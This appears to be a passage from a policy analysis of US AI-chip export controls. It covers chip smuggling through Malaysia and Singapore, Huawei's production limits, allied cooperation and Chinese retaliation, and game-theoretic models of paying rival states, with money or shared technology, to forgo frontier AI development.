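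The weakest input to Epoch AI's estimate is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI's central assumption is 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. CNAS's estimate for 2024 is close to Epoch AI's, but this offers only limited support because Epoch AI borrowed part of its model from CNAS.

Customs records are a more independent check. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the gap could be ordinary bookkeeping error, but most of it is hard to explain that way.

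### Supermicro and Megaspeed

Two cases account for nearly nine tenths of the compute in the public allegations. In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of servers through a front company. The indictment specifies only $510 million of servers that reached China, in April and May 2025, though prosecutors believe most of the $2.5 billion went there. Other cases are much smaller. A plea deal involving Hao Global covers 1,776 H100s, and Singapore arrested three people over servers worth $390 million.

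The other large case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown publicly where the other roughly 50,000 went, and Epoch AI's model allows that none reached China.

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to AFP's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and US agents inspected the company in Singapore. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Its public statement did not accuse Nvidia of wrongdoing, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

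Nvidia says the government never formally warned it about Megaspeed. Jensen Huang, who stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, told House investigators on 1 December that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China, to the best of his knowledge. A Democratic congressman said afterwards that Huang had accepted under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted there (Gioino 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*).

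Megaspeed's purchases were worth at least $4.6 billion. The controls rely on sellers to check their customers, but a seller has a commercial reason not to look too closely at a customer that large. Senator Tim Scott raised this problem at a hearing on 3 December, when he asked whether such companies could be trusted "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

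### Subsidiaries and distillation

Chinese companies also bought chips through subsidiaries abroad and kept them there. US rules have required a licence for such sales since November 2023. But after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, some sellers apparently assumed the licence requirement had lapsed too. A year later, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the requirement still applied.

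*The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) cites a source in the chip supply chain who put the number of chips sold this way in the hundreds of thousands. If they were Blackwell chips, 200,000 of them would equal about 450,000 H100s, a little less than Epoch AI's estimate for all smuggling. But a single anonymous source is thin evidence, and Nvidia said that BIS had already told it directly about the requirement. The guidance let data centres keep using the chips they had.

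A company can also make up for missing chips through distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a rival's stronger one. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this to American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. The main sanction is therefore to close the offender's account.

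Reuters reported in November that one US official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If distillation took two months off China's average lag, ending it would cut China's odds from 12% to about 7%. That probably overstates the effect on p, because a developer can only copy a model after its rival has built it, which makes distillation more useful for following closely than for drawing level.

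Distillation also complicates the case for withholding chips while still selling access to models. That access keeps V low, but it gives a rival the outputs it needs to distill them.

### How much of the lost odds evasion restores

Without the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, China would have had about 1.34 million at the end of 2025 instead of 2 million, a loss of three and a half months of growth in compute. Since Chinese models have lagged by about half as much as Chinese compute, their average lag would have been about 8.6 months instead of seven.

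The table assumes that China's odds would have been 20% without controls. With the controls and the actual amount of smuggling, they are 12%.

| Smuggled through 2025, in H100-equivalents | Average lag without smuggling | p without smuggling | Points restored by smuggling | Share of the fall restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 7.8 months | 10% | 2 | a fifth |
| 660,000 | 8.6 months | 8% | 4 | a third |
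| 1.6 million | 10.2 months | 5% | 7 | nearly half |

In the middle row, perfect border enforcement would have lowered China's odds by 12 percentage points, but smuggling cut that reduction to eight. If V is $500 billion and an attempt costs $25 billion, smuggling raises the price of China's restraint from $15 billion to $35 billion. If Chinese subsidiaries also held 450,000 H100-equivalents abroad, removing both those and the smuggled chips would lower the odds to about 6%.

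These estimates treat every chip as equally useful, so they can overstate or understate the value of smuggled chips. Many sellers move chips by the dozen or the hundred, and a developer can't easily combine chips scattered among many buyers for one large training run. But according to Epoch AI, around half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwell chips, which Chinese developers have no legal way to import.

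### Enforcement and chips that report their location

CNAS estimated that smugglers made about $140 million in profit in just three reported cases. BIS spent $55 million a year on enforcing export controls. Its total budget was $191 million in June 2025, when CNAS urged Congress to approve the White House's request for $313 million. CNAS also recommended paying whistleblowers a share of the fines, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does.

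Inspections help only if inspectors can tell which chips they are looking at. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee cited reporting that smugglers had sent servers to China and then disguised other machines as those servers.

CNAS therefore proposed that chips should have a way to verify their location. One method, also suggested in the diffusion rule, is to time a chip's reply to a nearby secure server. No signal travels faster than light, so if a server in Singapore gets a reply within two milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometres, which rules out mainland China. BIS could make regular location checks a condition of the export licence. If a chip stopped replying, investigators would know which one was missing and who had bought it.

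This would raise d for the exporters and cloud companies that the United States can punish. If they expected the authorities to catch and fine them more than a third of the time, smuggling would lose money at any price. The check would not catch a Chinese company remotely using a chip in Malaysia, because the chip would be where its owner said it was.

### Cheating on a paid deal

A state that has signed a deal can cheat too, by accepting the payments and secretly continuing its frontier AI work. The payments might even help fund that work. At US prices, $1.5 billion a year would buy about 45,000 H100-equivalents.

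The state in the earlier example would want $30 billion to give up a $20 billion attempt with a 10% chance of success. Suppose it receives that sum in yearly payments and loses almost all of them if inspectors discover a secret attempt, but can keep building afterwards. It then gains by cheating if the secret attempt is worth more than the chance of discovery times $30 billion. The state would have to keep a secret attempt small, so it would be less likely to succeed than an open one.

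| Odds of the secret attempt | Value of the attempt | Chance of discovery needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $30 billion | 100% |
| 8% | $20 billion | 67% |
| 6% | $10 billion | 33% |
| 4% | 0 | 0 |

If hiding cost the state nothing, paying it exactly its price for forgoing frontier AI would deter cheating only if discovery were certain. With a 50% chance of discovery, the payer would have to offer twice that price, or $60 billion. But inspections also deter cheating by forcing secret efforts to stay small, which makes them less likely to succeed. If a secret attempt has only a 6% chance of success, inspectors need to catch one in three, so a deal can hold even if monitoring misses most attempts.

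A secret attempt to build frontier AI should be easier to detect under a deal than smuggling is under denial. Inspectors start from a declared number of chips and can ask to see them, and a data centre with tens of thousands of chips is hard to hide because it draws tens of megawatts. Under denial, investigators have to follow individual chips through third countries, and usually lose track of them at the Chinese border. The gap in Megaspeed's stock was discovered because its data centres were in places where Nvidia could count the chips. Location checks would also work better under a deal, since inspectors could visit a chip that had stopped responding.

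Some cheating would be hard to detect under either approach. A small team can look for better training methods on a few hundred chips, or distil a foreign model through ordinary accounts, without building anything an inspector would notice. A state could do this for years and then leave the deal with a head start.

Punishment is also simpler under a deal, because the payer can stop paying without going to court. Under denial, prosecutors can take years to convict a middleman, and the state that ends up with the chips loses nothing. But the threat to stop paying is useless if the state received everything when it signed, and it weakens as a secret attempt gets closer to success. A state that put its odds at 50% would not give up an attempt worth $250 billion to save $30 billion in payments. The payer may also hesitate to accuse the state on ambiguous evidence, since ending the payments would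 remove the state's reason to hold back.

A deal would also give the state a reason to stop its companies from smuggling, because it could lose the payments if one of them broke the deal. China has no such reason now, but its government can control imports when it wants to. In 2026 it held back hundreds of thousands of H200s in Hong Kong that Chinese companies were eager to buy.

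## How long denial lasts

Smuggling chips and renting access to them weaken export controls that are still in force. The controls can also lose their effect over time or end. China may learn to make the chips it can't buy, allied governments may stop cooperating, retaliation may make the controls too damaging to keep, and the United States may trade them away in negotiations. If a state's chances of reaching the frontier then recover, paying it to forgo frontier AI becomes more expensive again.

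### China's own chips

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million, and they are much more powerful. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's output will be 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The main reason is that SMIC, the Chinese company that manufactures it, has no EUV machines. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's next generation fits 224 million. SMIC also takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend, compared with about three at TSMC for similar processes, according to JP Morgan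 estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

Memory is an even tighter limit at present. Epoch AI breaks down Huawei's 2026 output by where the memory comes from:

| Chip | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
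| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

Huawei's 950 chips, each counted as half an H100, add up to about 540,000 H100-equivalents. The older 910Cs supply the other 340,000, nearly 40% of the total, and they depend on foreign memory that Huawei can't legally replace. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks of this memory before the US controls of December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to use it up this year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

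Even the figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese memory may be too high. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making high-bandwidth memory in volume, and that Huawei had not named the source of the memory it was shipping. The processors are also in some doubt. TechInsights (2026), in *Can China even build data center AI chips?*, found that SMIC's newest process works for a phone chip but expects it to produce too many defects in the much larger chips that data centres use.

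Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by linking more of them, and plans a system that connects 8,192. But *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images that Huawei's flagship AI data centre has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest in the world.

The earlier method gives a rough estimate of how much Huawei's chips improve China's odds. It assumes that in 2026 the United States gets three quarters of Nvidia's output, and that China gets all of Huawei's plus as many smuggled chips as in 2025. It leaves out rented chips, licensed imports, chips from other Chinese designers, and American chips that Nvidia didn't make. The American total would rise from about 11 million H100-equivalents to 28 million, and China's from 2 million to 3.4 million. China's average lag would grow from seven months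 to between eight and nine, and its odds would fall from 12% to between 7% and 8%. Without Huawei's chips, they would fall to 5%. Huawei's chips therefore restore two or three percentage points, which is less than smuggling does, and China still falls further behind.

Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030. China probably won't have its own advanced lithography machines before then. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is at least 13 times its present output, but less than a fifth of the output Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

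### Whether the controls sped this up

China chose self-sufficiency in chips long before the US export controls, which critics often argue gave it a reason to build the industry they were meant to hold back. In 2014 its government published a national plan for integrated circuits and set up an investment fund that raised about 139 billion yuan. CXMT, now its largest memory maker, dates from 2016. Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018, four years before the first US rule on AI chips. The Ascend may still owe something to American pressure, because Washington had already cut off the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE, but the plan, the fund and CXMT all came before that.

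The controls brought Chinese chipmakers customers. Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia's chips when they can get them. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Without controls, Huawei would have had to compete for such customers against a better product. By June 2026, Huawei and Cambricon were set to dominate China's market for AI servers, according to Deng (2026) in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*. Their new customers bring in money and find faults in the software, which Epoch AI thinks could help Huawei improve faster than its chips' specifications suggest. Beijing has added to this effect by holding back Nvidia's H200s.

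The controls on chipmaking machines and memory, by contrast, limit how many chips Huawei can make for those customers. While Huawei is short of memory, more orders lead to few extra chips, but they help pay for factories that could matter around 2030. On this evidence, the controls increased China's demand for its own chips but reduced the supply, at least for this decade.

An older case shows how a refusal can start a domestic programme. In the 1980s India asked to buy a Cray X-MP supercomputer. The United States refused the version it wanted, fearing that India would use it for weapons research, and later supplied a weaker one for weather forecasting. In 1988 India set up a centre to develop its own supercomputers, and in 1991 the centre unveiled the PARAM 8000, which linked many small processors together, much as Huawei does now. India still relied on foreign chips, because the processors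 were transputers from the British company Inmos. China has to replace the chips, the memory and the machines that make them. PARAM is also a single case, and people remember it because it worked, so it can't show how often such programmes succeed.

### Allies and the record of CoCom

The Netherlands has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China, and since 2023 it has also required licences for some of the older machines that SMIC relies on. Japan began licensing exports of 23 types of chipmaking equipment the same year. Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on its own list of restricted buyers in 2025. South Korea contributes mainly through its companies, since US rules cover the high-bandwidth memory that Samsung and SK hynix make.

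Each ally's importance depends on the number of suppliers. Only ASML makes EUV machines, so the Dutch government can deny them to China or end that part of the controls on its own. High-bandwidth memory has suppliers in two countries, and both have to withhold it. One ally's defection would not undo all the controls, because China would still be short of memory even if it had EUV machines.

The allies lose sales as a result. China accounted for more than a third of ASML's revenue in 2024. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) says the first US rules drew in Japan and the Netherlands against their will, and that both were still resisting American requests to control end uses and restrict what their own nationals may do for Chinese chipmakers.

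The longest test of such cooperation was CoCom, a committee through which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan restricted exports to the Soviet bloc from 1950 to 1994. It was not based on a treaty, and its decisions had to be unanimous. Western European governments wanted more trade with the bloc than Washington did, and the members shortened their lists of restricted goods considerably in 1954 and 1958.

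In 1982 President Reagan applied US controls to equipment that European companies made under American licences, to stop them from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France told their companies to deliver anyway, and Reagan lifted the controls after five months. Around the same time, a Toshiba subsidiary in Japan and the Norwegian company Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers.

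CoCom shows that an alliance can keep export controls going for more than four decades, though with narrower lists and serious leaks. Its effect is less clear. Soviet computers stayed years behind and often copied IBM's, but central planning could explain much of that, and the historical studies that *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites found little effect from the controls.

CoCom may also be too hopeful a precedent. Its members all feared the Soviet army, and they disbanded the committee soon after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and gives members no veto over one another's exports. The Soviet market was small, so the Dutch government gives up far more trade when it restricts sales to China. The Netherlands is also much less likely to fight a war with China than it once was with the Soviet Union.

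### Retaliation

China's clearest response to the chip controls came in December 2024. The day after the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. All three have uses in electronics or defence.

China's strongest measure was on rare earths, metals used in the magnets of electric motors, missiles and many other products. China refines around 90% of the world's supply. It introduced controls on some rare earths in April 2025 and widened the controls in October, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Ford stopped a factory in Chicago for a week in May 2025 because it ran short of magnets. However, China imposed the April controls in response to new US tariffs, so not all of this disruption can be attributed to denying China chips.

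Beijing has since suspended both measures without repealing them. In November 2025 it paused the wider rare earth controls for a year, and on 9 November 2026 it extended the pause by only two months, to 10 January 2027. The ban on gallium and the other minerals is suspended until 27 January, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

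Between those two extensions, the United States announced its rule on remote access to chips. China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026), and its commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). A week later, China extended the minerals suspension anyway. It may be waiting to see how strictly the United States applies the rule.

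Retaliation adds to D, the cost of denial. If a shortage of rare earths cost the United States $10 billion a year, three years would cancel the $30 billion that denial saved in the earlier example.

In October 2026 China also proposed restricting exports of its own AI. The draft adds 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a list of controlled exports. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) says the draft would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data, and of designs for AI chips that combine several pieces of silicon in one package. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any country.

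Whatever the motive, these controls would do little harm to American developers, who don't need Chinese AI technology the way carmakers need magnets. They could matter more to other countries. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft doesn't cover use of Chinese models over the internet, and it exempts technology that is already public. If China later restricted the publication of new models, states that count on them as a backup would have more reason to build their own.

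### Controls as concessions

The executive branch usually sets US export controls. BIS can issue a rule without first asking for public comment and can withdraw one about as quickly. Even the Remote Access Security Act would only give BIS another power, without requiring any future administration to use it.

The US government has already traded export controls for access to rare earths. In May 2025 BIS told makers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell to China, and in early July it dropped the requirement after China agreed to resume rare earth shipments. Later that month the administration said it would let Nvidia sell the H20 again, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick linked the decision to the deal over magnets. In September BIS extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed firms. In November it suspended that rule for a year, when China paused its wider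 rare earth controls.

Companies that lose sales to the controls also press for changes. Between May 2025 and January 2026, Washington abandoned the diffusion rule, allowed H20 chip sales to China and eased its review of H200 exports, without requiring China to promise anything about its AI development. Once Washington trades a control for rare earths, that control can no longer reduce what China could ask for in return for restraint.

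BIS has loosened its controls only within limits. It has kept Nvidia's best chips from China since 2022, and the H200 was already well behind Nvidia's best when BIS eased its review of H200 exports. If the export threshold rises only as fast as the frontier, China can buy better chips every year and still be just as far behind.

The most recent changes have tightened controls. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reported that the remote access rule came out the same week as the president's trip, despite divisions within the administration. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, cite reports that Nvidia then told its manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks had paused loans for related data centres. They expect more restrictions.

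A later US government could still drop the controls. If the chance of that were 20% each year, the controls would have about a one-in-three chance of lasting five years. Restoring them afterwards would not recover the chips China had bought in the meantime. Politics may end denial sooner than Chinese engineering does, since Huawei is unlikely to catch up before 2030 and BIS can change a rule in a day.

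### The price of restraint when the odds recover

The price formula compares an attempt with no attempt, but a state under controls can also wait. Write p, V and c with a subscript t for their values t years from now, and let r be the interest rate. A state that promises never to build frontier AI gives up its best chance, whenever that comes, so its price today is

$$m = \max_{t \ge 0} \frac{\max(0,\; p_t V_t - c_t)}{(1+r)^t}.$$

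In the earlier example, the state's price without controls was $30 billion. Suppose that controls first cut its odds to 5%, and that the odds return to 10% over ten years as it builds its own chip industry. Suppose also that its government comes to see the denier as an enemy, and so values its own frontier AI more, and that the interest rate is 5%.

| | p | V | c | Value of an attempt at that time | The same in today's money |
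|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 5% | $500 billion | $25 billion | 0 | 0 |
| In 5 years | 8% | $600 billion | $22 billion | $26 billion | $20 billion |
| In 10 years | 10% | $700 billion | $20 billion | $50 billion | $31 billion |

An attempt today would not be worth its cost. But a permanent promise would also rule out the attempt in ten years, so the state would want $31 billion to make it, slightly more than if there had never been any controls. If V had stayed at $500 billion, the state would want $18 billion. Temporary denial would then have saved $12 billion, before counting what the controls cost.

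The result depends on the state being patient and expecting its odds to recover. A government that discounts the future at 15% a year would ask for only $13 billion. If a government thinks the controls will be permanent, its price stays at zero.

A temporary promise is much cheaper than a lasting one. At an interest rate of 5%, this state does best to wait ten years anyway, so it would give up nothing by promising to hold back for the next five, provided the deal let it keep building chip factories. It might still ask for something in return for accepting inspectors. Denial could therefore make a short pause almost free without lowering the price of a lasting one.

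### The argument from temporary delay

Defenders of the controls can accept that they will eventually stop working and still argue that a few years may be enough. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that the gap between the best American and Chinese chips will widen from five times to about seventeen times by 2027, and that the controls should stay. Epoch AI forecasts that China's chips will remain well behind until at least 2030. The United States and its allies could use that time to build very powerful AI first, make it safer, or negotiate from a stronger position.

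Temporary denial works if V, the extra value to the state of having its own frontier AI instead of buying access, falls before p, the state's odds of success, recovers. Suppose that in ten years p is back at 10%, but the leader has moved so far ahead that V is only $150 billion. An attempt would have an expected value of $15 billion and cost $20 billion, so the state would have no reason to make one, and nobody would need to pay it to refrain.

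In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described a plan that begins with denial and later pays states to renounce competition. Democracies would use their lead to isolate their worst adversaries until those states were "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world", a phrase The Cairo Review quotes critically. Under that bargain, the adversaries would give up competing and share in the benefits of AI.

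China's lag in AI has so far been much shorter than its lag in chips, although the argument for export controls assumes the two would be similar. Huawei's chips are about four years behind Nvidia's, but Chinese models have been only about seven months behind American ones, partly because Chinese developers also use Nvidia chips. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that no lead in AI lasts, because capabilities spread quickly. If that is right, the controls delay rivals by months, and the leader would need to gain something permanent in that time.

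The value of a delay also depends on when the most important AI systems arrive. If they arrive by 2029, the controls may well still be in force. If they arrive in 2036, China may by then have its own lithography machines, and the United States will have spent years paying for controls that no longer have much effect. Nobody knows the date, so a government can't tell in advance whether a given delay will be long enough.

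Denial also lasts only if the other side waits while the leader pulls ahead. The Cairo Review argues that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might act against Taiwan when it otherwise would not. If an attack stopped TSMC's factories there, the United States would lose far more computing power than China, because the controls have already cut China off from most of what TSMC makes.

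## Paying for restraint with access to technology

A deal for restraint can also end early because the paying state may stop paying. Spaniel's commitment problem arises when a state expects to lose its ability to build, for instance through new controls. In AI, restraint itself can cause that loss. While a laggard holds back, the leader keeps improving its models, and eventually it would no longer be worthwhile for the laggard to try to build its own. The leader can then end the payments without losing anything.

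The state in the running example could ask for $30 billion because it had a 10% chance of success. Suppose each year of restraint lowers that chance by one percentage point, while V stays at $500 billion and an attempt still costs $20 billion. After six years the chance falls to 4%, the expected gain from an attempt would only equal its cost, and the leader no longer has a reason to pay.

At the start of the sixth year an attempt is still worth $5 billion, so the state will wait only if it gets about that much for waiting. If the leader pays at the start of the year, the state can take the money and build anyway. If the leader waits until the end of the year, the state can no longer threaten to build, so the leader has no reason to pay. The state therefore builds in the sixth year. Knowing this, the leader won't make the payment due at the end of the fifth year either. The state expects that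 and builds in the fifth year, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. The two sides never sign a deal, even if both would prefer one to a race.

The leader could instead give the full $30 billion to a third party, which would release it year by year as long as the state kept its promise. But the third party would have to resist pressure from the leader. In September 2023, as part of a prisoner exchange, the United States let $6 billion of Iranian money move from South Korea to Qatar, for Iran to spend on food and medicine. A month later, after Hamas attacked Israel, American and Qatari officials agreed to keep Iran from using the money.

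### Stafford and Trager's model

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, asked whether a leader could pay in technology instead. In their model, two states compete over many rounds to reach transformative AI, a breakthrough that gives the first to get there a lasting advantage. Neither knows how many discoveries away it is. One state starts ahead, and the gap is the number of discoveries it has that the other lacks. Each round has three steps:

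1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1.
2. A state that does research may make a discovery. It may also cause an accident that harms both states.
3. The state that is ahead decides how many of its discoveries to hand over.

These are the values in their main example:

| | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance of a discovery in a round of research | 40% |
| Chance that a discovery at the frontier brings transformative AI | 10% |
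| Expected accident damage to each state from a round of research | 0.25 |
| Benefit per round from a discovery that only one state has | 0.9 |
| Benefit per round, to each state, from a discovery that both have | 0.45 |
| Benefit per round to the winner of the race | 1 |
| Loss per round to the loser | 4 |
| Discount for each round of delay | 5% |

A leader working alone would need 25 rounds on average to reach transformative AI.

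Under a sharing agreement, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one of its older ones, so the gap stays the same. The leader gains 0.9 a round from the new discovery and loses 0.45 by sharing the old one. The laggard gains 0.45 without paying for research, and because the leader has already tested what it shares, there is no new accident. The leader stops sharing after the last discovery, which brings transformative AI.

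The two states enforce this deal without an outside authority. If the leader fails to share or the laggard does any research, both go back to racing and never cooperate again. This threat continues to deter the leader because the laggard never falls further behind. Sharing technology can therefore work where money fails, because with payments alone the gap grows until the leader no longer fears a race.

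Whether both states prefer the agreement to a race depends on the gap. The laggard's chances in the table follow from the values above.

| Gap | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | Defects | Cooperates | Race |
| 2 | 24% | Cooperates | Cooperates | Agreement |
| 3 | 17% | Cooperates | Defects | Race |
| 4 | 12% | Cooperates | Defects | Race |

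At a gap of 1, the laggard would rather take its chances. At 3 or more, the leader is so likely to win that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect because the gap must be neither too small nor too large.

They contrast it with the Hopeless Laggard effect, in which a large enough gap always prevents a race because the laggard either accepts a deal or gives up without one. Which effect applies depends largely on how much ordinary discoveries are worth. In the example, these discoveries are worth enough that the laggard does research no matter how far behind it is. Each round of research costs it 1, plus 0.25 in accident damage, and has a 40% chance of producing a discovery worth about 8.6 over time, or 3.4 on average.

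High stakes make an agreement easier here. If losing the race reduced a state's payoff by only 1 per round instead of 4, the laggard would accept a deal at any gap, but the leader would never offer one because it would have too little to fear from a race.

The agreement can also survive poor monitoring. In one extension, the laggard can do research in secret, but using its findings or having an accident would expose it. For some parameter values it still gains nothing by cheating, because it receives the leader's discoveries for free and would have to pay for its own research. In another extension, the laggard can't see whether the leader has discovered anything, so the leader promises to share one discovery every few rounds. This also works for some parameter values, but the leader may go too long without a discovery, run out of discoveries to share, and set off a race even though it hasn't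 cheated.

### How denial can rule out a deal

Suppose chip controls push a laggard from two discoveries behind to three. Its chance of winning a race falls from 24% to 17%, so it gives up less by accepting a deal. But the leader no longer wants to share, so the two race. Controls that push a laggard from one discovery behind to two lead to a deal instead, because the laggard becomes willing to accept one that the leader already wanted.

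Under the price formula, a state stops trying if its odds are low enough. In this example it never stops, because discoveries short of the frontier earn back what they cost. China looks more like the example, since its companies earn money from AI models that are months behind the best American ones and would keep building them even with no hope of overtaking. China's place in the table is much harder to determine, because nobody knows whether a seven-month lag amounts to one discovery in the model's sense or five.

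In some versions of the model, denial does not rule out a deal. If ordinary discoveries were worth less than about 0.33 a round instead of 0.9, a distant laggard would lose money on research and drop out on its own, so the leader would not need a deal.

A leader that fears accidents enough will also keep sharing however far behind the laggard falls. In the example, a leader far ahead gains about 8.6 over time by withholding one discovery. It then loses about 6.4 in the race that follows, less than half of it from the laggard's accidents. If the expected damage from those accidents were about 0.45 a round instead of 0.25, the leader would lose more than it gained, so it would keep sharing. But this holds only if a distant laggard is dangerous. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a laggard that isn't very capable does not use a risky technology unless it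 catches up.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds a similar role for danger in agreements between rivals to slow down together. If the risk is high enough compared with the gain from going faster, each side keeps to the slower pace no matter how long cheating would go undetected. If the risk is low enough, even quick detection doesn't deter cheating. In between, the speed of detection matters because a delay gives the cheat a lasting lead. For example, a developer that agrees to move at half speed but secretly moves at full speed for six months before being caught gains three months on its rival.

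Money can also work, as long as discoveries come slowly. The laggard then has no reason to break the deal, even when the leader is one discovery away from ending the payments, because it can expect many more payments before that discovery. Stafford and Trager find some cases in which only money works. Money fails when discoveries are frequent and transformative AI is still far off, which describes AI in recent years fairly well.

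### Three proposals that pay in access

In the model, dropping an export control counts as sharing technology. Several proposals for governing AI would use chips or markets in roughly this way, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty links help with civil nuclear technology to a promise not to build nuclear weapons.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international organisation should certify countries. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews this scheme along with others. The third proposal is the draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

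| | What the state gets | What it gives up | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Chips Agreement | Advanced chips in large numbers | Frontier training without agreed safeguards | Suppliers stop selling if the state stops complying |
| Certification | Trade in AI products with certified states | Lax rules on civilian AI, and trade in AI products with uncertified states | The state loses its certificate |
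| Draft treaty | Chips, and supervised use of them | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Twelve months' notice, after which the state has no large AI clusters |

Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would turn today's export controls into a conditional offer. A new international agency would set safeguards for frontier AI and check whether countries follow them. Members would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that comply. A country that failed could regain access by complying again. Belfield would build up to the agreement in stages, starting with a register of chips that could rely on reports from just six companies, including Nvidia, TSMC and Microsoft.

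A member could still train the largest models in the world if it did so under the safeguards. The agreement would therefore bring its AI development under supervision while leaving its odds of reaching the frontier the same or better. Suppliers have leverage over members because chips go out of date quickly. A country that leaves can keep the chips it has, but within a few years they will be too old for it to compete.

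Belfield accepts that the scheme would encourage smuggling and that importers such as the United Arab Emirates might resent it. China might see it as hostile, but Belfield replies that the present controls give China no way to regain access. But Belfield expects that the agency would probably begin with American allies and leave China out, in which case the offer would not reach the country with the best odds.

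Certification relies more on access to markets than on access to chips. To earn a certificate, a country would have to enforce international standards at home and restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. Trager and colleagues add that certified countries could withhold specialised chips from them. They suggest requiring companies to get a licence to train a model above a certain size, and Scholefield and colleagues give their threshold as 10²⁴ operations.

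Certification also regulates frontier AI without forbidding it, and it covers only civilian uses. A government could keep its certificate while its army trained any AI system it liked. But certification partly solves the payer's commitment problem. The reward comes from every certified country, so one leading country can't end it by changing its policy, although a country would lose much of the benefit if the United States or China closed its market.

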